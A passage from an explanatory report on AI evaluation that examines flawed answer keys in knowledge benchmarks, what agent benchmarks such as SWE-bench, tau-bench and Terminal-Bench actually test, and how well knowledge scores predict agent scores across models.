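A model can also lose marks for correct answers when the answer key is wrong. Paquin and Jain compared their data with a published re-check of part of MMLU, which flagged 374 of 5,984 questions (6.25%) as faulty. The flagged questions had seemed much harder than the rest, as expected if good models were giving correct answers that the key marked wrong. Removing them didn't change the audit's main results. But if the same error rate holds across MMLU, a scientist who answered every question correctly might score only about 94%, and differences between models scoring above 90% mean very little.

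labindex reports an estimate by Epoch AI that about 8% of GPQA Diamond's questions may be invalid. If 16 of the 198 questions had no correct option, a model that knew everything else and guessed on those 16 would average about 94%. The current leaders score higher than that. There may be fewer bad questions than the estimate suggests, or the models may have met some of the expected answers in training.

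Even a worked example in Vals AI's GPQA prompt seems to have the wrong answer in its key. A chemist dissolves 0.056 grams of iron and gradually adds a permanganate solution with a concentration of 0.02 moles per litre. According to the official answer, the iron runs out after 25 millilitres. But 0.056 grams of iron is about one millimole, and each mole of permanganate reacts with five moles of iron, so 10 millilitres would be enough.

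### Right once or right every time

A benchmark score usually shows how often a model answers correctly on a single try. Research also depends on a model giving the right answer when a problem is slightly reworded. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tests this with tasks that need no special knowledge, such as counting how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. It has 136 groups of four closely related prompts. The researchers ran each prompt six times on 18 models and used the results to estimate how often a model would get all four prompts in a group right on four tries each.

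The best five models answered 96% to 98% of prompts correctly on a single try, but on average they got all sixteen answers in a group right only 85.8% of the time. GPT-6.2 Astra did best with 92.4%, and Gemini 4 Carbon, fifth on the list, reached 80.5%. Across all the models, about half of the shortfall came from prompts that a model failed every time, and the rest came from prompts that it sometimes got right.

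Among the twelve best models, failing one prompt in a group only weakly predicted failing the others. A model could answer one version correctly six times out of six and still fail a nearly identical one. This makes it riskier to assume that a model will apply knowledge it shows in a quiz to a combined task, where the same problem looks different.

In about 8% of the wrong answers, the model missed a changed detail and either solved the familiar version of the problem or accepted a false premise. For example, it might give the textbook answer to a well-known riddle even though the key condition had changed. On the original riddle, that answer would have been correct and would have looked like reasoning.

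These results measure everyday reliability more than research ability. Kelly and colleagues kept only starting prompts that at least one of five recent models had failed, so the failure rates don't represent simple questions in general. Errors in visual perception made up 73% of the wrong answers. The top nine models did better on groups of text-only prompts, answering every prompt correctly in 83% to 97% of those groups.

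The benchmark also doesn't show that people are more consistent than models. Individual human testers answered 90.8% of the starting prompts correctly, which is lower than the best models' accuracy on a single try, and nobody asked them to repeat the task. If a person's errors were independent, someone with 90.8% accuracy would give sixteen correct answers in a row only about 21% of the time.

### What question sets are still good for

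GPQA tests reasoning as well as recall. One sample question gives the lifetimes of two quantum states and asks which energy difference would allow a physicist to tell them apart. Answering it requires knowing that a short-lived state has an uncertain energy, calculating that uncertainty from the lifetime, and comparing the result with four options. Other questions need less work. One asks what a chemist means by saying that some compounds are "on top of each other", which requires knowing some laboratory slang and making a single inference.

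Burnham of Epoch AI argues that a high GPQA score supports the limited but useful conclusion that a model can solve self-contained, graduate-level science problems, including ones that only a specialist could solve. GPQA cannot measure how much such a model would help a working scientist. Tom Adamczewski, an engineer who builds benchmarks, also at Epoch, is more concerned about the gap between scores and practical effects. In 2020 he would have expected a system that scored 50% on GPQA-style questions to affect the economy much more than such systems did. He suspects that long, complex real-world tasks are inherently difficult to turn into a benchmark.

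A saturated test can still identify a weak model. If a new system scored 50% on GPQA, a chemistry laboratory would have good reason to doubt the system's answers.

Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (May 2026) offers another defence of reasoning tests. When an agent fails a complete, practical task, someone has to find out why, and one possible reason is that it couldn't reason through a problem that came up along the way. A separate reasoning test can check for this, provided it is hard enough for models to fail. The essay accepts that GPQA is "clearly saturated" and that people should test AI on complete, practical tasks.

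To make such tests, Epoch AI recommends giving up at least one of four usual features: text-only questions, short tasks, easy grading, and a difficulty level that human experts can reach. In one informal trial, its staff laid out the parts of a piece of IKEA furniture and asked models which step of the instructions first used each part. The best models scored around 40%.

The argument also applies to knowledge questions. If an agent missed the swapped blood samples, the multiple-choice question about XIST would help show whether it didn't know the biology or failed to apply it.

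## What planning, tool-use and coding tasks ask for

The second claim in the complaint is that an agent can pass agent tasks without expertise in a field such as biology or law. Reading a few tasks closely is a good first check, because it shows which knowledge a task provides and which the agent must already have.

### One task from each of four benchmarks

GAIA is a set of 466 questions that require an AI assistant to browse, read files and calculate. One question is how many people actually enrolled in a clinical trial on *H. pylori*, a stomach bacterium, in acne patients in early 2018, according to the website of the US National Institutes of Health. The agent has to use whatever tools the tester provides to find the government's register of trials, pick the right trial and copy the enrollment figure. The grader then compares its answer with the stored one, 90. The subject is medical,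 but the agent doesn't need to know why researchers would study a stomach bacterium in acne patients. Asthana and colleagues class GAIA as a test of "generic agentic skill", which fits this question well.

In tau-bench, which the company Sierra released in 2024, the agent works in customer service while a second language model plays the customer. One customer wants to exchange a keyboard for one with clicky switches and a thermostat for one that works with Google Home. The agent has tools to read and change the shop's database and must follow a written company policy. The policy requires it to confirm the customer's identity, list the details of the exchange and get an explicit yes. It can make only one exchange per order, so it must include both items in the same exchange. The grader compares the final database with the one the correct exchange would produce.

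The policy supplies every rule the agent needs and forbids it to use procedures from elsewhere, so ten years in retail would give a person little advantage over a careful newcomer. In the study that Caban cites, agents that did nothing could pass airline tasks because the grading method treats an unchanged database as correct when the policy requires the agent to refuse a request.

SWE-bench contains 2,294 problems from real Python projects. Digital Applied (2026) calls scores on SWE-bench Verified, a 500-task subset checked by people, the industry's standard headline number. One problem comes from Astropy, a software library for astronomers. A user reported that a function gave the wrong answer when one combined mathematical model contained another. The agent gets this report and the code as it stood at the time, and has to find and repair the fault. The grader runs the project's tests to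 check that the fault is gone and nothing else has broken. The developers' repair changed a single line, which had filled part of a table with ones instead of copying in values that the program had already calculated. The agent must be fluent in Python and able to follow how the library builds its tables, but it does not need to know any astronomy.

In Terminal-Bench, the agent types commands into a computer's text interface. Each task is a folder containing an instruction, a computing environment and a test script, according to Epoch AI's *Terminal-Bench*. One task is to make a security certificate for an internal web server. The instruction gives the key length, the certificate's lifetime, the names to include and the folder to save it in. The agent must know how to use OpenSSL, a standard program for making certificates.

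Other Terminal-Bench tasks need knowledge from outside computing. In one, the agent gets a Raman spectrum of graphene, which records how the material scatters laser light, and must fit curves to its "G" and "2D" peaks. The instruction doesn't give the peaks' positions, so the agent has to know some materials physics or look it up. The Terminal-Bench team listed scientific workflows among its task types when it launched the benchmark with 80 tasks. So if expertise means expertise outside computing, the claim is right about the first three examples but not about every agent task.

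### Why designers leave expertise out

Automatic grading works best when a task has one correct result. A written policy can determine that result, whereas expert judgement often allows several defensible results. For example, one biologist might switch the labels back on the swapped blood samples, while another might exclude both samples. In *Beyond Task Success*, Liu, Tan and colleagues (2026) built 191 tasks that a program can check. In 148 of them, agents apply explicit rules or standard procedures. One example is an expense audit in which the agent compares a spreadsheet with a photographed receipt and finds the reimbursement rule in a policy document.

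Tasks of this kind are also cheap to write. Liu and colleagues spent about $12,000 on the whole project, or $63 per task, including evaluating 27 models.

*OSWorld* is a benchmark in which agents operate desktop programs and websites. *OSWORLD 2.0* (2026) introduces a harder version with 108 tasks, which take people a median of about 1.6 hours. The tasks cover areas such as research, creative production and business. Trained annotators, rather than practitioners in those areas, produced about 90% of them after learning each field from YouTube tutorials, official documentation and experiments with the software. Interviews with practitioners yielded good tasks but cost too much to use widely. A task that someone can write and check after watching tutorials probably requires little expertise beyond what the tutorials teach.

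Leaving out expertise also makes failures easier to interpret. GAIA uses questions chosen to be simple for people, who answered 92% correctly, while GPT-4 with plugins answered 15%. One OSWorld 2.0 task is to submit an expense claim through an old company website. The agent gets a tutorial, but it must also notice an email that arrives partway through and ask the user about an inconsistency. Claude Opus 4.8 completed only 20.6% of the benchmark's tasks. Agents typically lost track of constraints, missed new information, guessed instead of asking, or didn't check their work. If the tasks had also depended on unstated accounting rules, it would have been harder to tell whether an agent failed because it didn't know the rules or because it was careless.

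### What the tasks are about

Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, compared 43 agent benchmarks with the US labour market. They used O\*NET, a US government database that describes the work people do in each occupation and sorts occupations into 23 job families. They sampled 10,288 of the 72,342 benchmark tasks, and GPT-5 matched each task description to job families and work activities. Two people checked 90 of the tasks, and agreement was about 90%.

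The tasks were heavily concentrated in computing and mathematics, which employ 7.6% of US workers. Management accounted for 1.4% of the matched examples, architecture and engineering for 0.7%, and law for 0.3%. These fields have plenty of computer work that an agent could attempt. Wang and colleagues estimate that 88% of management work is digital, as is about 70% of the work in the other two. They conclude that benchmark builders have followed "methodological convenience", favouring fields where tasks are easy to specify and check.

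Together, the benchmarks had tasks related to 13 of the 23 job families. SWE-bench's tasks related to three, OSWorld's to seven, Terminal-Bench's to nine and GAIA's to eleven. But a task can relate to a field without requiring expertise in it. The question about the acne trial could count as medical work, although anyone who can use a search engine could answer it. The survey therefore probably overstates how much expertise outside computing the tasks require.

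Exact coverage figures also depend on how researchers label the tasks. Wang and colleagues found that their benchmarks covered 35 of O\*NET's 41 general work activities. *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation* (2026) mapped 452 public benchmarks, including question sets, onto the same 41 activities and found that they covered only 24. It lists only two benchmarks under developing objectives and strategies, one of which is the bar exam. Both surveys found a shortage of management tasks, so that finding is safer than any exact percentage. *Designing Benchmarks for Knowledge Work* (2026) proposes a shared vocabulary of 18 work activities, which could make such surveys easier to compare.

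### Scores in late 2026

The best models have nearly saturated several of the older general benchmarks. R&D World (2026) compiled the June scores below from company documents. The later scores come from Artificial Analysis' *Terminal-Bench 4.0 Benchmark*, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, and Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 4.0*, which also lists results for other benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Highest listed score | Model | Source |
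|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 95.5% | Claude Mythos 5 | R&D World, June |
| SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of coding tasks | 80.3% | Claude Mythos 5 | R&D World, June |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 88.0% | Claude Mythos 5 | R&D World, June |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 67.2% | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Artificial Analysis, November |
| OSWorld-Verified, the short tasks | 85.4% | Claude Mythos Preview | R&D World, June |
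| OSWorld 2.0, complete tasks only | 44.3% | Claude Opus 5 | Snorkel AI, October |
| OSWorld 2.1, with partial credit | 89.3% | Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic, November |

The last two rows are not comparable. On OSWorld 2.0, Opus 4.8 scored 54.8% with partial credit but completed 20.6% of the tasks, so a model that scores 89.3% with partial credit may leave many tasks unfinished.

Some testers have dropped the older benchmarks. *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (2026), which examines whether models have memorised SWE-bench, cites a post by OpenAI on why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding ability. Vals AI has archived Terminal-Bench 2.1, on which the top three models were less than two points apart on 1 October (Vals AI, *Terminal-Bench 2.1*, 2026). Models had improved quickly. No model had reached 65% on the slightly earlier version 2.0 when Merrill et al. presented it in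 *Terminal-Bench* (2026).

Artificial Analysis now runs τ³-Banking, a customer-service benchmark that succeeds tau-bench. The agent has to search a large, unorganised knowledge base to resolve a bank customer's problem. The relevant information is therefore harder to find, but the benchmark still supplies it.

### Software as a field of expertise

The main objection to the second claim is that coding benchmarks do test domain expertise, in software. Most lawyers and biologists could not repair the fault in Astropy, even with the user's report. A good repair also takes judgement, because the agent has to decide where the fault lies and avoid breaking code that depends on the same function. SWE-bench is therefore a combined benchmark for software, by the definition used here.

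This objection is sound, but it doesn't refute the claim for other fields. A high coding score might indicate ability in those fields too, because much modern research consists of writing programs to analyse data. Wang and colleagues accept that better software skills could speed up many other kinds of work. But repairing the crashing script in the blood-sample example required no knowledge of biology.

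One way to investigate is to add scientific content to a coding benchmark's format, which is roughly what two benchmarks released in August 2026 do.

### Scientific work in a terminal

Terminal-Bench-Science consists of 70 tasks that researchers contributed from their own fields. The Terminal-Bench team received 920 proposals and approved 464. Reviewers checked that each task was scientifically valid, that a program could grade it, and that current models did not solve it easily.

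The tasks vary in how much knowledge they supply. One sample task in Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench-Science* is to classify 40 lakes on the Greenland ice sheet by how they drain, using satellite images and a written protocol from experts. The protocol plays much the same role as the shop's policy in tau-bench. Another task is to identify the types of cell in melanoma samples from the proteins the cells carry, and it seems to supply less of the biology the agent needs.

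The table compares scores on this benchmark with scores on two versions of the general benchmark. The Terminal-Bench team published most of the version 3.0 scores. Snorkel AI lists the version 3.0 score for Opus 5 and the version 4.0 scores.

| Model | Terminal-Bench 3.0 | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Terminal-Bench-Science |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 14.3% | 17.3% | 3.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 20.8% | 21.5% | 8.6% |
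| Claude Opus 4.8 | 21.1% | 23.6% | 10.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.4% | 37.3% | 22.4% |
| GLM-5.3 | – | 41.8% | 8.1% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 33.8% | 44.5% | 21.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 42.7% | 53.9% | 30.0% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | – | 57.9% | 40.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | – | 58.2% | 68.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | – | 64.8% | 63.3% |

Every model with a score on version 3.0 did 10.6 to 12.7 points worse on the science tasks. The Terminal-Bench team says the gap is deliberate, because reviewers adjusted the difficulty to challenge the newest models, mainly Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The drop should not be attributed to the science, since reviewers could have produced a similar one with software tasks by rejecting those that these models solved easily.

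Changes unrelated to subject matter can have an equally large effect on scores. For version 4.0, the Terminal-Bench team gave agents eight hours per task, repaired 19 tasks and removed eight, and Fable 5's score rose by more than ten points. Results also differ between testers on the same benchmark. Snorkel AI reports a score of 40.0% for Fable 5.1 on the science tasks, while Anthropic reports 52.6%.

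The strongest models no longer do consistently worse on the science tasks than on version 4.0. GPT-6 Astra scored about ten points higher on the science tasks, and Opus 5.5 did about equally well on both. The best score on the science tasks was 30.0% in August, and by November Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 74.6%.

Models with high coding scores on version 4.0 also tend to do well on the science benchmark. Snorkel AI lists 14 models on both, and the rank correlation is about 0.88, partly because the general benchmark, version 4.0, includes some science. But the general score can be a poor guide when choosing between two particular models. GLM-5.3 beat GPT-5.6 Sol on version 4.0 by 41.8% to 37.3%, yet it scored 8.1% on the science tasks to Sol's 22.4%, even though reviewers had used Sol to set the difficulty of those tasks.

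### Repairs to scientific software

*SWE-bench Science* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) applies the format of SWE-bench to 119 tasks from 98 scientific software projects. One task is to fix a bug in bedtools, a program that compares positions on a genome. A single DNA read can match the genome in several separate pieces. The program should add up the overlap of all the pieces and then check whether the total is large enough, but the faulty version checked each piece separately. For each task, the agent gets the code, a description of the problem, any scientific definitions it needs, and some public tests. The agent succeeds only if its repair also passes every private test. These tests vary the data and conditions to catch repairs that work only on the public cases.

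The best agent, Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code, completed 47.9% of the tasks, although it averaged 96.6% on the public tests. That completion rate is about half the top score on SWE-benchVerified, but the two benchmarks differ in several ways besides science. Xu and colleagues removed overly simple repairs and wrote private tests to expose partial repairs. Their reference repairs add an average of 118 lines, whereas the developers' repair to Astropy changed one line.

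Xu and colleagues also classified 639 failures by cause, across the eight agents they tested. Of these, 28% came from a wrong or incomplete scientific idea, and 24% came from applying a correct idea only to the visible case. The largest group, 33%, were repairs that fixed one part of the program but not the parts connected to it. The remaining 15% treated a symptom instead of its cause. The last two groups, roughly half of the failures, look like ordinary software mistakes, though the categories depend on the researchers' judgement and a single failure could have more than one cause.

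The results by task type also suggest that scientific reasoning is not the main obstacle. In 52 tasks, the agent repairs a known fault, as in the original SWE-bench. In another 49, it starts from a puzzling scientific result and has to work out the cause. All eight agents did better on the second type, and Opus 5 completed 65.3% of those tasks but only 38.5% of the first type. If scientific reasoning were the main obstacle, the agents would more likely have done worse on the second type. However, the private tests for the known faults may have been stricter.

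The most direct evidence comes from an experiment in which Xu and colleagues ran two models on 91 of the tasks, with and without extra scientific guidance such as equations, expected properties and suggested repair strategies. The guidance resembled a skill file, which is a set of written instructions that an agent receives with its task. The code and tests stayed the same. DeepSeek-V4-flash completed 23.1% of the tasks with the guidance and 16.5% without it, but GPT-5.6 Sol did worse with it, completing 31.9% instead of 36.3%. After reading some of Sol's attempts, Xu and colleagues suggest that the guidance sometimes led the model to settle on the supplied explanation too early.

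Both differences could be due to chance. DeepSeek solved nine tasks only with the guidance and three only without it, while Sol solved eight only with it and twelve only without it. If the guidance had no effect, splits at least this uneven would occur about 15% of the time for DeepSeek and 50% of the time for Sol. Both versions included the definitions needed to make sense of a task, so the experiment tests the value of additional advice and can't show how the agents would do with no scientific help.

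## Do knowledge scores predict agent scores?

Researchers test whether knowledge scores predict agent scores by calculating the correlation between the two across many models. A correlation of 1 means the scores rise together in a perfect straight line, 0 means they have no linear relationship, and −1 means one falls in a perfect straight line as the other rises. A rank correlation uses only the order of the models on each test.

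Published results seem to conflict, mainly because the studies compared different sets of models. Knowledge scores separate weak models from strong ones well, but they don't reliably predict which of two similar models is the better agent.

### Weak correlations

*APTBench* (Qin, Xi and colleagues, 2025) collected published scores for 12 models, though not every model had a score on every benchmark. Six models scored between 86 and 88 on MMLU, yet their scores on SWE-bench Verified differed by about 30 percentage points. The paper also compared scores on five question sets, covering knowledge, mathematics and short coding problems, with scores on four sets of agent tasks, and found that most of the correlations were negative. For example, Qwen3-235B had the highest MMLU score but did worse on Terminal-Bench than many models with lower MMLU scores.

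However, the two scores in each pair came from different versions of the same model. The MMLU score came from the base model, which has only learned to predict text. The agent score came from the version that the developer had then tuned to follow instructions and use tools. A difference between two models' agent scores could therefore come from the tuning. This comparison is useful to a developer deciding which base model to tune, but a laboratory choosing between finished products would want both scores from the finished version.

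*Before They Can Solve* (Yu, Bukharin and colleagues, 2026) made a similar comparison for ten models. It compared the base versions' scores on six coding tests with the tuned versions' scores on SWE-bench Verified.

| Test for the base model | What it asks for | Rank correlation with SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | Write a short function | −0.39 |
| MBPP | Write a short function | 0.09 |
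| CRUXEval-I | Work out a program's input from its output | 0.39 |
| LiveCodeBench | Solve a programming-contest problem | 0.46 |
| CRUXEval-O | Work out a program's output from its input | 0.76 |
| RepoBench | Complete code that depends on another file | 0.83 |

None of these tests lets the model explore or act, but the two best predictors still predicted agent scores fairly well. The questions in those two tests cover a program's behaviour or the links between its files, which an agent also has to understand when it repairs software.

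*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) also found a very low correlation for HumanEval, 0.04 with MMLU-Pro. This suggests that writing short functions and answering hard knowledge questions are nearly unrelated, but it isn't direct evidence about agents, because HumanEval is not an agent test. The result was also unusual, since correlations among eight older benchmarks in the same study ranged from 0.42 to 0.96.

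### Strong correlations

Epoch AI calculated rank correlations between every pair in a set of benchmarks and found a median of 0.73. Each pair had at least five models in common. Epoch sorted the benchmarks into mathematics, coding, reasoning and other, and gives a median of 0.68 for pairs from different categories and 0.79 for pairs from the same category. Its description of the method swaps these two figures, but the first version is probably right because it fits Epoch's conclusion that correlations across categories are nearly as high as those within them. The number of benchmarks also differs, with 15 in the description of the method and 17 in the summary. These categories don't separate knowledge tests from agent tests, so 0.68 is only a rough guide to how well one kind predicts the other.

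*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) used a larger sample of 156 models and ten widely used benchmarks. It applied factor analysis, which looks for a small number of hidden abilities that could explain the correlations among many scores. One factor was enough, and it explained 75% of the variation. If all ten benchmarks depended equally on that factor, the correlation between any two of them would be about 0.75, which is close to Epoch's median.

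*AgentVQA* (2026) introduces a benchmark of the visual understanding that agents need, and reports a lower rank correlation, 0.59, between models' scores on it and their scores on 150 questions from GPQA Diamond. Gemini 3.1 Pro ranked second on AgentVQA and fifth on GPQA.

### One large component and a smaller one

Principal component analysis is another way to summarise a large table of scores. The first component is the weighted sum of benchmark scores that varies most from model to model. The second is the weighted sum that captures as much of the remaining variation as possible while being uncorrelated with the first. The first component would account for nearly all the variation if every benchmark measured the same thing, and no component would stand out if each measured something different.

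Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applies this method to benchmarks created since 2023. The first component, which Epoch calls general capability, accounted for about half of the variation. Its large weights were all positive, including those for GPQA Diamond (0.30) and SWE-bench Verified (0.23), so models that scored high on this component tended to do well on both benchmarks.

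The second component was much smaller and only borderline significant. Agent benchmarks had positive weights in it, including OSWorld (0.35) and The Agent Company (0.42), a test of office work. Two vision tests had negative weights, as did the hardest tier (−0.26) of FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics. If two models have the same general capability, the one that scores higher on this component therefore tends to be better at agent tasks and worse at advanced mathematics. The five highest-scoring models were all versions of Claude and the five lowest were all from OpenAI, so Epoch named the component "Claudiness". The models date from 2024 and 2025, and the contrast between the companies may have changed since.

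The first component's share depends on which benchmarks are analyzed. Krakauer found 90% with 19 models and five benchmarks, none of which was an agent test. Epoch's lower figure comes from a more varied set that included agent tasks, games and video.

Krakauer also removed the first component and correlated what remained. Seven of the ten correlations were negative, and the average was −0.24. Removing a shared component from five scores with nearly equal weights produces an average of about −0.25 by arithmetic alone, so the average is not evidence for Krakauer's interpretation that specialised abilities lie beneath the general one. The individual correlations are more informative. GPQA still correlated positively with competition mathematics (0.59) but negatively with HumanEval (−0.68).

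Epoch AI uses the general component in its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines dozens of benchmarks into one number. For each benchmark, Epoch fits an S-shaped curve that gives the expected score at each value of the index. A model needs results on at least four benchmarks, but these can differ between models, so the index can compare models that were never tested on the same benchmark. The scale is arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet set at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. When Epoch launched the index, a gain of five points roughly matched a doubling of METR's time horizon, which measures the length of tasks an agent can complete.

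Epoch also publishes separate indices for mathematics, software and cybersecurity. A model might have a general index of 155 but do as well on mathematics benchmarks as a typical model at 160. Someone choosing a model for one kind of work would miss that difference by looking only at the general index.

### Why similar models weaken the correlation

Range restriction, the shrinking of a correlation when researchers compare only subjects with similar scores, explains much of the apparent conflict between these studies. For example, height predicts weight well among people in general, but poorly among people whose heights are within a centimetre of one another.

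Suppose that knowledge and agent scores correlate at 0.90 across a wide range of models. Knowledge scores then account for 0.90² = 0.81 of the variance in agent scores, and other factors account for the remaining 0.19. Among models with similar knowledge scores, the standard deviation of those scores might be only 0.3 times as large. The variance due to knowledge would then fall to 0.81 × 0.3² = 0.073, while the variance due to other factors would stay at 0.19. Knowledge would account for 0.073 / 0.263, or 28%, of the variance, and the correlation would fall to √0.28 = 0.53.

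In general, if *r* is the original correlation and *u* is the new spread divided by the old one, the restricted correlation is:

*r*′ = *ru* / √(1 − *r*² + *r*²*u*²)

The last column of this table gives the chance that, of two models picked at random, the one with the higher knowledge score also has the higher agent score, assuming both scores follow bell curves.

| Spread of knowledge scores | Correlation | Chance that the better-scoring model is the better agent |
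|---|---|---|
| Full | 0.90 | 86% |
| Half | 0.72 | 76% |
| 0.3 | 0.53 | 68% |
| 0.1 | 0.20 | 56% |

The six models in *APTBench* were within two points of one another on MMLU, so we should expect a very weak correlation between their MMLU and agent scores even if MMLU predicts agent scores well across all models. Similarly, the top three models on GPQA Diamond in September 2026 were less than one point apart, so their GPQA scores are almost useless for choosing between them.

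The formula assumes that the relationship is a straight line and that the scatter around it is the same everywhere. The first assumption can fail when a test is saturated, because a small difference in scores near the top may reflect a large difference in ability.

Range restriction also can't explain every weak result. It can shrink a positive correlation towards zero but can't make it negative, so the negative correlations in *APTBench* must have another cause, such as chance or developers who favoured one ability over the other. Yu and colleagues suggest that bunched scores partly explain their own weak results. MBPP scores ranged only from 67.2 to 86.0, while SWE-bench scores ranged from 38.8 to 80.6. But RepoBench, the best predictor of the six, had an even narrower range, from 73.2 to 82.8, so the content of a test evidently matters as well as the spread of its scores.

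### Few models and different release dates

Many of these correlations come from very few models. If HumanEval scores were unrelated to agent scores, a sample of ten models would still give a correlation at least as far from zero as −0.39 about a quarter of the time. Krakauer required at least five models for each correlation. If the correlation of 0.04 came from only five, the data would be compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.87 to 0.89.

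*Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) compared MMLU scores with results on R-Judge, which tests whether models can recognise unsafe behaviour by agents. One R-Judge measure correlated with MMLU at 0.85 across the first nine models, but at only 0.16 when the sample grew to twenty. Another R-Judge measure correlated with MMLU at 0.71 in the full sample, so the choice of measure can matter as much as the choice of models. Epoch's median correlation of 0.73 is more reliable than any of these figures because it summarises more than 100 pairs of benchmarks.

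Epoch's figure has the opposite weakness, because differences in release date can make a correlation look stronger. Its data for METR's time horizons run from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025). Opus 4.5 would outscore GPT-2 XL on almost any test, including tests unrelated to agents.

Krakauer estimated the size of this effect by fitting a straight line to each benchmark's scores over time, then correlating how far the scores fell above or below those lines. Release date accounted for 47% to 72% of the variation in scores, depending on the benchmark. Removing this trend lowered the average correlation from 0.82 to 0.71 and the first component's share of the variance from 90% to 77%. The benchmarks therefore correlate partly because newer models are better at everything, but models that scored well for their release date on one benchmark still tended to do so on the others.

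Using a slightly smaller set of benchmarks, Krakauer found that the first component explained 92% of the variation among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but only 64% among those released from September 2024 on. Krakauer links the fall to the arrival of models specialised in reasoning. However, the later group had only four models, and scores bunching near the top could produce the same fall by restricting their range.

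Model size can have the same effect as release date. When Kearns accounted for size separately in a statistical model of benchmark scores, the dominant factor disappeared. The remaining abilities predicted scores on unseen benchmarks more accurately than those from an existing method.

### Questions chosen to predict agent scores

A few well-chosen questions can predict agent scores better than many ordinary tests do. In *PACE*, Song, Sutawika and colleagues (2026) started with nearly 60,000 questions from 19 non-agent benchmarks, including MMLU and GPQA. For each of four agent benchmarks, they selected the 100 questions that best predicted the scores of a group of models, and used them to predict the score of a model left out of the group. They repeated this with each of 14 models as the one left out.

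The predictions were off by 3.8 percentage points on average, and the rank correlation between predicted and actual scores averaged 0.81. For SWE-bench Verified, the average error was only 2.1 points, but the rank correlation was also lower, at 0.67. Similar scores among the 14 models would explain this, because small errors can then change the order. The questions cost less than 1% as much to run as the agent benchmarks.

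The selection doesn't support using a general knowledge score as a substitute for an agent score. Many of the questions that best predicted SWE-bench Verified scores involved visual puzzles and web pages, even though the agent tasks contain only text. Few involved writing code, perhaps because most of the models already did that well. The questions were useful because they separated strong models from weak ones, which they might stop doing as models change. The SWE-bench Verified result also depended heavily on one statistical step that allows for noise in the agent scores. Without it, the correlation fell from 0.67 to 0.39.

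Qin and colleagues built a different test, also called APTBench, from records of agents and people completing tasks. They cut each record off at some point and asked base models to choose or write the next step. The questions keep much of the content of agent work, but the models don't have to carry it out. When Yu and colleagues ran the test on their ten models, scores on the software questions had a rank correlation of 0.88 with scores on SWE-bench Verified. The rank correlation for the web research questions was 0.90.

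Yet Yu and colleagues also judged 43% of the 1,682 software questions they audited to be invalid, because the official answer was wrong or another option was equally good. In the part about handling errors during software installation, 90% of the questions were invalid. That part didn't measure what its builders intended, but it still ranked models in a fairly similar order to SWE-bench Verified, with a rank correlation of 0.77.

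### Training for both

Even a strong correlation can't show that knowledge makes a model a better agent. Developers want their models to do well on both kinds of test, so they may train for each separately. Suppose a company adds biology textbooks to a model's training data and, in a separate project, trains it to repair software. Its scores on GPQA and SWE-bench would both rise, even though neither project contributed to the other's gain.

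Epoch AI describes two possible worlds that would produce much the same benchmark scores. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, so improving that ability improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, models have many separate abilities, and developers improve all of them because customers want them all. Epoch sees the Claudiness component as a little evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents and its models were unexceptional at advanced mathematics.

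On *APTBench*'s software questions, Qwen3-4B averaged 38.75 and SmolLM3-3B averaged 24.34, although the two models have similar designs and sizes. Qin and colleagues attribute such gaps mainly to whether developers had included training data suited to agents. They didn't test this by varying the data, so other differences between the models could also be responsible.

Epoch suggests testing models on something unusual that developers are unlikely to have trained for. In a deep world, the scores should still correlate with general capability. Haznitrama and colleagues did something close to this by adapting three psychological tests for ten models. The combined score correlated at 0.86 with the models' average on 11 standard benchmarks, as expected in a deep world. But one part, a set of picture puzzles, correlated at only 0.09 with that average. Ten models are too few to settle the question,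 and the puzzles may have tested image perception more than reasoning.

Knowledge scores may predict agent scores because the two abilities are closely linked, or only because developers have tended to improve both together. If the abilities are linked, a laboratory that relies on a knowledge score should still find it a useful guide when developers change their methods. If they aren't, the score could stop predicting agent performance as soon as a developer trained for knowledge and neglected agent work. Researchers could test this more directly by improving only a model's knowledge and checking whether it became a better agent.

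### GPQA as a check on a research system

Some developers already use knowledge questions to check systems built for research. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng et al., 2025) describes a Google system in which several agents propose scientific hypotheses, criticise them and compare them in pairs. Each hypothesis gets an Elo rating, which rises when it wins a comparison and falls when it loses. The system uses these ratings to decide which ideas to develop, so it matters whether a high rating indicates a good idea.

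New hypotheses have no answer key, so Gottweis and colleagues used GPQA Diamond to test their system's Elo ratings. They gave the system each question as a research goal, grouped its answers by rating, and found that higher-rated answers were generally more accurate. The top-rated answer to each question was correct 78.4% of the time. This shows that the ratings can identify correct answers to difficult science questions, but applying the result to new hypotheses assumes that the same judgement works when nobody knows the answer. The researchers also had experts assess some of the hypotheses and tested others in the laboratory.

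They also used GPQA to measure how much individual parts of the system contributed. In one test, they ran the agent that reviews hypotheses with and without web search. On GPQA, search barely changed its ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, which rose from 0.643 to 0.651 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But when they asked the agent to rate the novelty of ideas that other scientists had already published, its average rating fell from 6.14 out of 10 without search to 2.38 with it. Search kept the system from presenting old ideas as new, but would have seemed almost worthless if judged by GPQA alone.

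## Experiments that give agents domain knowledge or tools

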